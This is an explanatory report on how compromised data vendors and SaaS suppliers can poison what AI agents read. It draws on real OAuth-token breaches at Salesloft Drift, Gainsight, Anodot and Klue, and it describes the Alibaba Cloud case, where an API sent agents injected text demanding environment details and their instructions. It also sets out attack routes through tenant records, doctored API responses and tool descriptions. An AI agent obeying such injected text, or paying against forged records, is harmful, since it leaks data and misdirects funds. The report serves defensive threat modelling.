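# How compromised data vendors and SaaS providers can poison the information AI agents use

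## What AI agents read from outside suppliers

An AI agent is an AI model that reads information, chooses steps and acts through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, update sales records, review contracts and pay bills. Much of what these agents read comes from data vendors or is stored in systems that other firms run. An attacker who breaks into one of those firms may be able to change the information there, and agents at many of its customers may then act on it. This is context poisoning, which means changing what an agent reads to change what it concludes or does.

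Context is all the text and data a model has when it decides what to do next: its standing instructions, the user's request, documents, search results and replies from other software. A plain chatbot has a context too, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps track of a task over many turns, plans a series of actions and uses tools to change things outside itself. A poisoned context can therefore lead an agent to make a wrong payment, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

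### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer's finance department uses an AI agent. An invoice for €48,200 arrives from a parts maker, with a bank account number. The agent looks up the parts maker in the manufacturer's CRM (customer relationship management system, a database of the firms and people a company deals with) and finds the account number on file. It searches a shared drive for the contract and the finance department's payment policy. Then it requests the parts maker's company record from a data vendor, a firm that supplies records such as company profiles, prices, risk ratings or threat reports. If the amounts agree, the account numbers match and the risk rating is good, the agent schedules the payment. Otherwise it passes the invoice to a person.

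The CRM, the drive and the vendor's records are context sources, systems whose content enters the agent's context while it works. The manufacturer runs none of them. The CRM and the drive belong to software-as-a-service (SaaS) providers, firms that run software for their customers over the internet and usually store their data. Both SaaS providers and data vendors are suppliers, which here means outside firms that run a context source. Within the CRM, the manufacturer has its own tenant, a separate area in a product it shares with many other customers. Suppliers also have their own suppliers. For example, the data vendor may buy its account numbers from another firm, which is then a fourth party to the manufacturer and which the manufacturer may never have heard of.

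Suppose an attacker changes the parts maker's account number in the CRM and sends a matching invoice. Because the numbers match, the agent pays the attacker. The agent had permission to take every step, which fits Chu's observation that agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which is bad on its own. The changed number is a false record, which is supplied data that contains no instruction but states something untrue. The attacker could instead add a line to a document on the drive instructing any agent that reads it to skip approval for this firm. This is indirect prompt injection, a form of context poisoning in which the supplied content contains instructions that the model may follow.

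Final approval by a person is a weaker safeguard than one might hope. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a finance operator who approves a fraudulent supplier payment because an AI assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned entry in the assistant's memory had influenced the verification.

The more the manufacturer depends on a source, the more a compromise of that source would hurt it. Dependence here means how far the agent's actions would change if the source were false or missing, and how much harm that change would do. The agent might pay exactly the same invoices without the risk rating, but it would pay the wrong person if given a false account number.

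### How supplied text reaches the model

The agent reaches these systems through connectors, software that lets an agent or an outside product read from or write to another system. A connector usually gets access with an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one application use another on a customer's behalf. An administrator at the manufacturer signs in to the CRM, reviews the permissions the connector requests, and approves them. The CRM then issues a token, which the connector sends with each request. The CRM checks the token and its permissions but doesn't ask for a password or login code. With the common type of token, anyone who copies it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. A firm that sells connectors may hold tokens for hundreds of customers, which makes it an attractive target even if it stores none of their records.

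Some suppliers also run an MCP server, a program that offers data and tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. When the agent's software connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, inputs and a description in ordinary language, and the software adds the list to the model's context. When the model requests something, such as the record of a company with a given registration number, the software forwards the request to the server and adds the answer to the context too. An attacker who controls the server can therefore tamper with both the tool descriptions and the data. Chu warns of malicious servers that look legitimate to the agent but hide instructions in their tool descriptions to extract sensitive information.

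A shared drive may hold a million pages, far too many to fit in a model's context, so the agent relies on retrieval, which searches the documents and adds only the best matches to the context. Usually, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the agent's query the same way and scores how well each passage matches, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the query and doesn't reflect whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

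By the time an item reaches the model, it has often lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. The CRM may well record which employee or connector last edited the account number, but the model commonly receives only the number.

### One stream of text

A language model processes its context as one long sequence. Developers use special markers to show where the operator's instructions end and a tool's answer begins, and AI companies train their models to give the operator's words priority, but this training produces only a tendency. Conventional databases separate the two more firmly, because a program looking up a customer can send the command and the customer's name separately, so a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. A language model has no separate slot for data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SOK*, a survey of attacks on agents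 at run time, call the result "Prompt–Data Isomorphism", because text that should have been passive can become an active instruction while the model works. They doubt that delimiters around untrusted text will solve this, since an attacker can steer the model through the meaning of the text and leave the formatting intact.

Even with better markers, the invoice agent would still have to follow some of the instructions it reads. The payment policy on the drive is a list of instructions, and the contract's thirty-day term fixes when the agent should pay. A model that ignored every instruction in supplied data could not do the job. It has to work out which instructions carry authority, and much of its evidence is the text itself. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has more or less given up on the boundary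 between instructions and data as a sole defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past it, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop a false record, because an altered account number contains no instruction. A model that resisted every injected command would still read the number, compare it with the invoice and pay. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that "context *is* code" fits an injected instruction but doesn't fit a wrong account number well.

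### Software libraries and live records

Companies already have ways to guard against bad software from suppliers. Engineers whose program uses numpy, a popular mathematics library, list it in advance and can pin it to one exact version by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If a single byte changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation stops. Yang and colleagues contrast this with an AI agent, which assembles its dependencies while it runs, as the model picks out documents and tools that seem relevant. The table below adapts their comparison to the invoice agent.

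| | Software library | Data vendor's company record |
|---|---|---|
| When it enters the system | When engineers build or deploy the program | While the agent works on an invoice |
| What the company can check beforehand | The exact file | The vendor and the connection, but not next week's record |
| When it should change | When an engineer moves to a new version | Whenever the facts change |
| What an attacker exploits | Flawed or malicious code | Wording or values that alter the agent's choice |
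| Whether outputs come back as inputs | Rarely | Yes, if the agent writes to systems that agents read |

Yang and colleagues describe the run-time supply chain as open-ended and impossible to enumerate. That is true for an agent browsing the open web, but only partly true for the manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer signed contracts with its suppliers and can list its connectors, but it cannot list in advance which records the agent will read or who will have last edited them. Yang and colleagues also contrast the "verified vendor" of ordinary software with the "runtime information sources" of an agent, but here the data vendor is both. The manufacturer may have vetted that vendor carefully, but the vetting covered the company, not the individual records the agent reads.

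Vendor records are harder to protect than software libraries because they are supposed to change. A hash protects a library because the file should stay the same, but companies switch banks and their ratings fall, and customers pay the vendor to keep its records current. The manufacturer needs a way to tell a correct change from a malicious one, and a hash cannot do that. A digital signature from the vendor cannot do it either. It proves that the record came from the vendor's systems, but after a breach, the tampering may have happened inside those systems.

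### The attacker

In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves malicious content in wikis, code repositories, forums or tool registries, where it lies dormant until an agent fetches it. They call this attacker the "Man-in-the-Environment", or a "runtime supplier", and write that the environment "effectively becomes a malicious upstream vendor". In their running example, an agent booking travel to a conference in Berlin searches for hotels, reads on a blog that one of them offers a corporate discount through an outside service, and then downloads and runs a code library that the blog suggests. The attacker doesn't have to break in or tamper with the model, its standing instructions or the underlying servers.

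In this case, the attacker has broken into a SaaS provider or data vendor, or has stolen the access that one of them holds, and can write to at least part of what customers' agents read. As before, the attacker has no foothold in the manufacturer's network and cannot change its model or prompts.

An intruder with write access to a supplier's systems can edit the record an agent is bound to consult, in the field where the agent looks for it, under the name of an approved supplier. An outsider can only publish a blog post, or fill in a web form that feeds the CRM, and hope that an agent picks it up. A filter for untrusted web content would probably let the edited record through. Depending on where the intruder got in, the same access may also open many tenants at once. Fewer attackers will probably manage this, because they have to defeat a company with a security team and logs. Experiments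 with planted content are still informative about breached suppliers, since the model receives the same words whoever put them there, but their estimates of how often an agent will encounter the poisoned text are much less applicable.

OWASP's lists have no single entry for this risk. The closest entry on its list for agents, first published in December 2025, is Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers third-party agents, tools and related artefacts that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit" and includes datasets among the components it names. But a security team could file the same incident under other entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario): Identity & Privilege Abuse for a stolen token, Agent Goal Hijack for an injected instruction,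 or Memory & Context Poisoning for a false record. OWASP's separate list for language models also spreads the risk across several entries. The current edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency third, supply chain fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, misinformation seventh, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (used for retrieval) ninth (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Its supply-chain entry concerns models, training data and add-ons to models, so a live company record fits it poorly.

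The ranking is based mostly on opinion. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that a vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of it and a collection of 7,714 incidents for the rest. If only the incidents had counted, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have ranked near the top. OWASP attributes the low count for injection to heavy spending on defence. The high count for misinformation is weak evidence about tampered suppliers, because the category includes errors that models make without any tampering.

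### Theft and alteration

An intruder in the CRM can copy records or change them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities* uses the traditional division of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a compromised supplier can damage any of the three. Copying records breaches confidentiality. It requires only read permission, is complete once the intruder has the copy, and harms the people and firms in the records whether or not the manufacturer uses agents. Changing records damages their integrity and requires write permission. The change may have no effect until an agent or employee relies on the record, perhaps months later.

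The clean-up also differs. After a theft, the manufacturer needs to know which records were copied, and the supplier's access logs may be enough to show this. After an alteration, it needs to know which records are wrong, when they became wrong, and what its agent did based on them. It can find this out only if the supplier kept earlier versions of the records and the manufacturer logged what the agent read. Breach notices mostly deal with copying, so a customer who learns that an intruder "accessed" its data still does not know whether the data are correct.

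Theft and tampering can each lead to the other. Stolen invoices show an attacker which payments are due, for how much and to whom, which is most of what a convincing forgery requires. Altered text can also make an agent steal data. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which a hidden instruction in an email thread makes an agent respond to a request for a summary by sending out earlier emails and attachments. What an intruder can do depends heavily on the permissions that come with the stolen access. A token that can only read contacts allows theft but not tampering. Many connectors can also write data, often because somebody once wanted the agent to log its calls or keep a field up to date.

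## How attackers have breached suppliers and what access they gained

Since mid-2025, attackers have repeatedly broken into suppliers and used the suppliers' access to steal data from their customers. The best-documented cases began at Salesloft, Gainsight, Anodot and Klue, and most of the known victims had records stolen from Salesforce, a widely used CRM. Investigators reported no changes to customers' records. But some of the stolen access tokens probably let attackers edit records as well as read them, and the attacker at Klue also altered Klue's own software.

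Attackers first targeted individual Salesforce customers. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes how, from mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious app that looked like Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk. Each successful call gave them access to one company. They then turned to firms whose products connect to Salesforce, where one break-in could yield tokens for many customers. The attackers used connections that customers had approved, and their requests often looked like the approved product's normal activity. Microsoft does not attribute any of these attacks to a flaw in Salesforce.

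### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software to sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent for finding sales leads. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce and other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025) reports the company's account of the break-in, based on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep their software code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that GitHub runs). The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift.

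The intruder was able to move from GitHub to AWS because Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, according to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025). Deployment secrets are the credentials that let a company's build system install software on its servers. When The Hacker News (2025) covered Salesloft's update that September, it was still unknown how the intruder had gotten into GitHub.

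*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's report, dates the theft of customer data to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker, whom Google calls UNC6395, counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce tenant, then exported them. The attacker used a Python program to repeat the process for each customer. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI*, a Google analyst says one token stolen from Salesloft was enough to reach the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

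Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce spoke of a "small number" of customers, and 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them when The Hacker News published its report. The number of companies that lost data probably lies between 22 and Google's figure.

Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August, 11 days after the first known theft and about five months after the intruder first appeared in its GitHub account. The next day Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and the attacks stopped. Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google advised customers to treat every token stored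 in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, so those that had checked only their CRM had to check everything else connected to Drift too.

### Gainsight and Anodot

Gainsight makes software that helps companies keep their customers. According to Microsoft, in November 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to gain lasting access to several customers' tenants through the connections between Gainsight's apps and Salesforce. They searched the tenants, ran bulk queries and copied accounts, contacts and support cases, without causing the unusual sign-ins that security teams normally watch for. Microsoft doesn't say how the attackers first got into Gainsight, how many customers were affected, or how long the attack went unnoticed.

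In April 2026, attackers stole authentication tokens from Anodot, a company that detects anomalies in other companies' data. They used the tokens mostly against customers of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse where companies pool records from many systems for analysis. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* (2026), an alert from a security network for retailers and hotels, collects the parties' statements. Snowflake confirmed unusual activity affecting a small number of customers and locked the accounts it thought were at risk. ShinyHunters, the extortion gang that claimed the theft, said there were dozens of victims and hinted that it had been inside Anodot for some time, though gangs have an obvious reason to exaggerate both. How the attackers first got in and how long they went undetected remain unclear.

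The attackers also tried the stolen tokens on Salesforce but were caught before they could take data, which ShinyHunters attributed to AI detection. The same set of stolen tokens worked on another platform, which suggests that a platform's monitoring matters about as much as the supplier's.

In the same month, attackers breached the web-hosting company Vercel through Context.ai, an AI product. NHIMG, which trains companies to manage the credentials that software uses, classifies this case, too, as an OAuth supply-chain breach.

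### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells market intelligence. Its Battlecards product gives sales teams briefings on their competitors and exchanges data with their CRM, so Klue is both a data vendor and a SaaS provider. The Klue breach has the fullest public record of these cases because several of Klue's customers were security companies that published what they found.

The attacker got in with a GitHub personal access token, a string that gives its holder access to code without a password. According to Huntress (2026), one of those security companies, Klue had created the token to prototype an integration that the company later abandoned. BetaKit reports that the token dated from a limited pilot in 2022. Four years later, it still worked and let its holder change Klue's code. CrowdStrike, which Klue hired to investigate, did not establish how the attacker had obtained the token.

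On 11 June the attacker used the token to add code to Klue's integration service, the part of its system that connects to customers' software. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) states that the attacker collected customers' access tokens and refresh tokens there. Access tokens usually expire fairly soon, but a refresh token lets its holder obtain new ones without asking the customer again. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, names nine products that the stolen tokens could connect to, including Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack. The data thefts that customers reported to Klue were from Salesforce and from Gong, which analyses sales conversations. But a company's agents may well search the other products for policies and contracts, and the attacker could have tried to steal those too.

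Inside a customer's Salesforce tenant, the attacker listed every type of record the token could reach, then downloaded the records in batches. *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) reports nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes at one customer. The largest theft in Obsidian Security's *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026) took about 13.9 million records. At another customer the attacker queried more than 100 types of record, including support cases, file attachments, contracts and quotes.

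Little of this data theft looks selective. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found bursts of requests that failed because the attacker had asked for tables that were too large or that the account had no permission to read. Huntress found that its stolen data included a file named after the payments company Stripe that contained only a few dates. Huntress had installed a Stripe integration but never used it.

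Datadog Security Labs saw the first activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Salesforce, rather than Klue, raised the alarm on 12 June, and Klue shut down the affected servers and the GitHub token that same morning. Detection therefore took about a day, counted from the first theft. Counted from the loss of the GitHub token, nobody knows. (Klue says that it replaced the OAuth credentials that morning as well, while Datadog Security Labs puts the revocation for all customers on 13 June.)

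Customers found out more slowly. Klue issued a general alert on 13 June without saying whose data the attacker had reached. Autodesk, the design-software company, heard from Klue on 16 June. On the same day, an extortion group called Icarus emailed Huntress employees with the subject line "top secret email" and gave them 48 hours to get in touch. Icarus claims to have been active since 28 April 2026.

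Klue has not published a victim count. FINRA counts more than a dozen organisations that have confirmed an impact. NHIMG traced a much higher figure, 195, to a second extortion group that was demanding money at the time.

### Whether the stolen access could write

Approving a product's connection to Salesforce often allows it to write data as well as read it. Workato's *Salesforce*, documentation for a product that links business applications, lists a single permission, called "api", as required for its connection to read and write data. What the connection can then do depends on who approved it. Introw, which makes software for managing sales partners, tells customers that its product can read or edit whatever the authorising user can. If an administrator connects such a product from their own account, the token can edit whatever the administrator can. The customer can create a separate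 user with fewer rights for each product, but this takes extra work. Drift, Gainsight and Klue also connected to Salesforce through OAuth, so the same rule probably applied to their tokens.

The table compares what the attackers did with what the published accounts establish about their ability to write.

| Breach | What the attacker did | Could the access write? | Reported changes to customers' records |
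|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Queried and exported records, read some email, deleted its own query jobs | Unknown for customers' records | None |
| Gainsight | Queried and exported records | Unknown | None |
| Anodot | Copied data, mostly from Snowflake | Unknown | None |
| Klue | Added code to Klue's service, then queried and exported customers' records | Yes for Klue's code; probably for some customers' records | None |

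Klue's tokens are the most likely to have allowed editing. Valence Security's *The Klue Breach* (2026) describes the product as "pulling and pushing data" in the CRM, and pushing data requires write access. Valence sells security for such connections and was not Klue's investigator, so it is describing how the product works, not reporting what the stolen tokens allowed. McCabe and Feminella also point out that the attacker's access depended on how each customer had set up the integration.

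The only hint that the Drift attacker could change data in Salesforce is that it deleted query jobs, which are requests for bulk data that Salesforce keeps on a list. The attacker was trying to cover its tracks, but the logs survived. The token could evidently delete jobs that the attacker had created. That is a more limited permission than editing a customer's account records, though a product that collects sales leads would normally need to create records for them.

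The evidence behind the last column is stronger for some victims than for others. It is strong for Huntress, whose staff went through the Salesforce logs and found that effectively all of the malicious requests went to the address that runs queries, and a query cannot change a record. Other victims may have looked less widely. Datadog Security Labs published searches to help them find data access. These covered read requests, which made sense for a theft, but a customer that ran only those searches would not find an edit. Some products also don't make their access logs readily available, so Huntress advised customers to ask the vendors for them. For Gainsight and Anodot, "none" means only that Microsoft and RH-ISAC describe theft and nothing else.

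Access to a supplier's code may matter more than any token. Klue's integration service exchanges data with its customers' CRMs, and the attacker could change the code that the service ran. That access might have let someone alter competitor reports on their way to customers or use Klue's own servers to edit sales records. CrowdStrike found no evidence that the attacker went beyond systems related to the integration service, and NHIMG reports that Klue has seen no sign that the attacker affected content stored on its platform. The Drift attacker was similarly able to set up automated jobs in Salesloft's GitHub account. In both cases where investigators have traced the intrusion back to the supplier's systems, the attacker could change something where the supplier builds its software.

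### Why one break-in reached so many customers

Salesloft kept Drift customers' tokens in its own cloud, so anyone who controlled that cloud could open the customers' CRMs. SpecterOps points out that most of these customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app within Salesforce. Their security also depended on Salesloft's GitHub account, but GitHub was a fourth party to them, and few would have had any reason to ask how Salesloft used it.

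Drift and Klue worked in the background at all hours, so their connections had to stay active without an employee signing in every day. Refresh tokens make this possible, but they also give a thief the same lasting access. McCabe and Feminella warn that resetting a password does not cut off someone who holds a refresh token, and that the customer or supplier has to revoke the token itself. Datadog Security Labs saw the Klue attacker use refresh tokens in only some of the affected tenants. The attack lasted about a day, so the attacker may not have needed them in the others.

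The permissions also seem to have been broader than the work required. It is hard to see why a product that prepares briefings on competitors would need to read more than 100 types of record. Obsidian Security notes that few integrations have a legitimate reason even to request the full list of record types. Granting broad permissions is easier for an administrator setting up a new product, because the product will work the first time and nobody has to find out which fields it uses.

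People also forget about old credentials and integrations. Klue forgot a credential from 2022, and Huntress had an unused Stripe integration in its CRM, which did no harm only because it was empty. Microsoft finds that organisations commonly create applications for a single task and rarely remove them afterwards, and the applications keep their permissions. An unused connection is in some ways worse than a busy one, because nobody would notice if it stopped working, so nobody has a reason to look at it.

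Because the tokens were valid, only unusual behaviour could reveal the attack. Klue's product had always identified itself to Salesforce as one Python program, connected from Google's cloud and used version 64 of Salesforce's interface. According to Obsidian Security, the attacker's connections identified themselves as a different Python program, came from unfamiliar addresses, used version 59 and downloaded enormous numbers of records. A more careful attacker could have avoided most of these signs. Requests sent through Klue's own servers would have come from the usual addresses, and an attacker who wanted to edit 20 records would not have needed the downloads. The quick detection at Klue is therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice tampering.

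### Why attackers have preferred theft

Data theft is easy to repeat because Salesforce tenants have much the same structure. A program that steals data from one will work on the next, and the attacker doesn't need to know what any of the companies does. At the Drift customers that Obsidian Security studied, the first probes all came from one address within two hours. Altering records takes research, because the attacker must find out which field an agent or employee relies on, what they will do when it changes, and how that action will bring in money.

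Attackers can also profit from stolen data in several ways. Larsen and colleagues judge that the Drift attacker mainly wanted credentials that could open further systems. The attacker searched the stolen records for AWS keys, Snowflake tokens and passwords, which people sometimes paste into support cases. Mandiant had not seen anyone use those credentials by late August 2025. Icarus wanted a ransom. It invited Klue to pay on behalf of its customers, and told the customers to make contact themselves if Klue did not. On 22 June it published data from Huntress and several other companies. Three days later, as NHIMG recounts, Klue told customers that Icarus was taking steps to delete the data, but by then a second group was demanding payment for data it said it had taken from Icarus. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that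 attackers have also been taking AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running AI models on someone else's account.

Tampering also has to stay hidden for longer than extortion. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the breach, and the victim then revokes tokens and searches its logs. Someone who has changed a bank account number needs the victim to suspect nothing until the payment has gone through. To tamper with data, a group that has built its business on leak sites and threatening emails would have to learn less conspicuous methods, closer to those used in invoice fraud.

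Whether altering records is worthwhile for the attacker depends partly on the expected return, which is roughly n × p × v − c, where n is the number of records changed, p is the chance that someone acts on a changed record before anyone corrects it, v is the attacker's gain each time, and c is the cost, including research and bank accounts to receive the money. Suppose an attacker changes 40 parts makers' account numbers in the manufacturer's CRM, and each parts maker is owed €48,200. If employees telephone to confirm every new number, p might be 1%, and the expected return before costs is €19,280. If the invoice agent only checks that the invoice and the CRM agree, p might be 25%, and the figure rises to €482,000. These probabilities are invented, but using agents can raise p because an employee may find a new account number odd and call to check it.

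AI agents may also let attackers reuse one attack against many companies. If hundreds of companies use the same agent product with the same CRM, an attacker needs to work out only once which field to change, and can then reuse that research just as they would reuse a program that steals records. One supplier's tokens would then give access to many companies where the same change works. Each change could also be worth far more to the attacker than an invoice. A false price might influence a large purchase, and a false risk rating might make companies drop a competitor.

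Some attackers would not need to make money from tampering. A government that wanted to disrupt another country's manufacturers could count wrong orders and missed payments as success. Extortionists could change a few records and demand payment to reveal which ones. A victim without earlier versions of its records would have trouble telling whether the extortionists' claim was a bluff, and might have to check everything its agents read.

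## How altered content reaches an agent

The attackers who breached Salesloft and Klue used customers' connections to steal data. An attacker could instead insert false data by editing a customer's records with a stolen token, altering records or responses inside the supplier's systems, rewriting the tool descriptions that a supplier sends to agents, or posting to a shared registry that anyone can join. These routes differ in how many customers they reach and in who holds the evidence.

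| Route | Who must be compromised | Which customers it reaches | Where the trace is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing records in a tenant | A firm that holds a token with write permission | Each customer whose token the attacker has | The customer's own tenant |
| Changing records or responses at the supplier | The supplier, or one of its own suppliers | Everyone who requests the record, or only those the attacker picks | The supplier's logs and code history |
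| Changing tool descriptions or guidance | The supplier's MCP server, or the code behind it | Everyone whose agent connects to the server | The supplier's code history, and any copies the customer kept |
| Posting in a shared registry | Nobody | Everyone whose agent looks up the entry | The registry, often in public view |

### Editing records in a customer's tenant

In the case of the manufacturer whose agent checks account numbers in a CRM, the attacker breaks into a firm whose product connects to that CRM and copies the manufacturer's token. The attacker doesn't have to defeat the CRM provider's own security, however strong it is. The attacker uses the token to list the types of record it can access, finds the field that holds account numbers and sends an ordinary update request. The CRM saves the new number, and the agent reads it when the parts maker's next invoice arrives, possibly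 weeks later.

The attacker could also put malicious text in a CRM's many free-text fields, such as call notes and support cases, which agents read. This can do damage even when the agent belongs to the CRM provider. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes weaknesses in Salesforce's own agents that exposed CRM data to attackers through prompt injection.

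An attacker using this route has to alter each tenant's data separately. A program can repeat the same edit across hundreds of tenants, but customers add their own fields and keep bank details in different places, so some edits will miss the intended data.

The customer's main advantage is that the evidence stays with it. A CRM normally stamps each record with the time of the last edit and the account that made it. Here that account is the connector's, and if the connector edits such records every day, the entry looks routine. Many CRMs keep earlier values only for fields that an administrator has chosen, so the old number may be lost. Without that history, the manufacturer may be able to see that the connector changed the record on Tuesday but not what it contained before.

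### Changing records or responses at the supplier

A data vendor often keeps one database for all its customers, so a single edit to a parts maker's listing can reach every customer who looks it up. This also makes the edit easier to catch, because the parts maker may check its own listing or another customer may call to ask why the account has changed.

An attacker can avoid this by leaving the database alone and altering the program that answers requests. Customers' software gets its records through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests data from another. A doctored API program could fetch the correct record and swap the account number before sending it. Staff who checked the database would find the right number. The attacker could also limit the swap to certain customers, because each request normally carries the customer's key and a short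 text, called the user agent, that identifies the requesting software. The manufacturer's agent would then get the false number, while an employee who looked up the same company on the vendor's website would get the true one. The attacker at Klue had roughly the access this attack would need, with code running in the service that exchanged data with customers' CRMs.

The supplier holds nearly all the evidence in its database log, code history and records of what software it installed and when. The customer has only the answers it received, if it saved them. If a fourth party sent the false record, even the supplier's logs may show only a normal delivery of data.

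### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

In December 2026 the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its own service had been returning instructions written for AI agents. As far as anyone has established, no attacker was involved, but the case shows how an API can send agents something other than what they requested, and how hard it is for a customer to find out why.

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had an agent query Alibaba's services through the company's official command-line tool. The queries worked for about an hour, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Then calls to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail, although one storage path kept working. Some of the errors came with 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent.

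The text described its sender as an "analysis proxy" that required an "attestation" from the client. It told the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's Git email address, the machine's public IP address and cloud region, and the code repository's address. The agent was also to report its name and model, which it would find in local configuration files, as well as its task, instructions, limits and list of tools. The developer noted that his queries needed none of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the text said the request would be refused if the agent did not comply, and offered a code that would supposedly let later requests through. The reply was to go to an address on Alibaba's own domain.

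The developer sent nothing and looked for the source of the text. He first suspected something between his computer and Alibaba. When a program connects to a server over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate that a recognised authority has issued to whoever controls the domain. The program checks the certificate, and the two sides then encrypt their traffic so that nobody in between can read or change it. The developer repeated his requests with a separate program that verified the certificate, and it was valid for Alibaba's API domain. His Mac had no extra certificate that would have let an interceptor pose as Alibaba.

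He then considered whether someone had tampered with his copy of the command-line tool, but a different client got the same text, so the tool was not the cause. The text appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string, and small changes to the string produced ordinary errors. Cornelißen reports that the string alone was enough, even without access keys. All these tests came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba's statement soon settled where the text had come from.

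On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud's customer service posted an explanation on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said a user's high-frequency calls through an agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt to collect details of the environment. According to the post, the purpose was to distinguish suspicious automation from ordinary use, and Alibaba would use the details only for security. The company said it would in future take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and would no longer return them as prompts.

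If the rate of requests was the trigger, it's odd that a single request with the right string was enough. The earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged the developer's setup, but The Hacker News found nothing to confirm this or rule it out. Alibaba hasn't said whether any agent sent data back. Cornelißen found no security notice and no confirmation that the promised change is in place.

About 40 minutes before the developer's queries began to fail, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger had published the same text, with the same error code. A target in a private bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws) had sent it to his AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two incidents. The target might have been Alibaba, or the target and Alibaba might use the same anti-bot product. If they share a product, its maker would be a fourth party to every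 Alibaba customer.

Alibaba Cloud's documentation, *AI Mode*, describes an optional setting that marks each request as coming from an AI agent, for troubleshooting and call statistics. It is unclear whether the developer had switched it on. An intruder in a supplier's systems could use a label like this to send altered answers only to agents, so staff who tested the service by hand would see nothing wrong.

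The certificate was genuine throughout and correctly showed that the response came from Alibaba's systems. The Hacker News points out that this does not make the instructions in a response safe to follow. HTTPS protects against someone who interferes between the supplier's server and the customer, but if an attacker controls the server, HTTPS delivers the altered text intact. Rules that trust a whole domain have the same weakness. Cornelißen observes that a company whose agents were allowed to send data only to Alibaba's domain would still have let this data out.

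### Changing tool descriptions and guidance

A record affects an agent only when the agent looks it up, whereas a tool description is in the agent's context for every task. An attacker who can edit the tool descriptions on a supplier's MCP server could add a line telling the agent to always call a certain tool first, or to send that tool certain information. Every connected customer's agent would receive the line the next time it connected. Administrators usually review a tool when they first approve it, and may never see later changes to its description.

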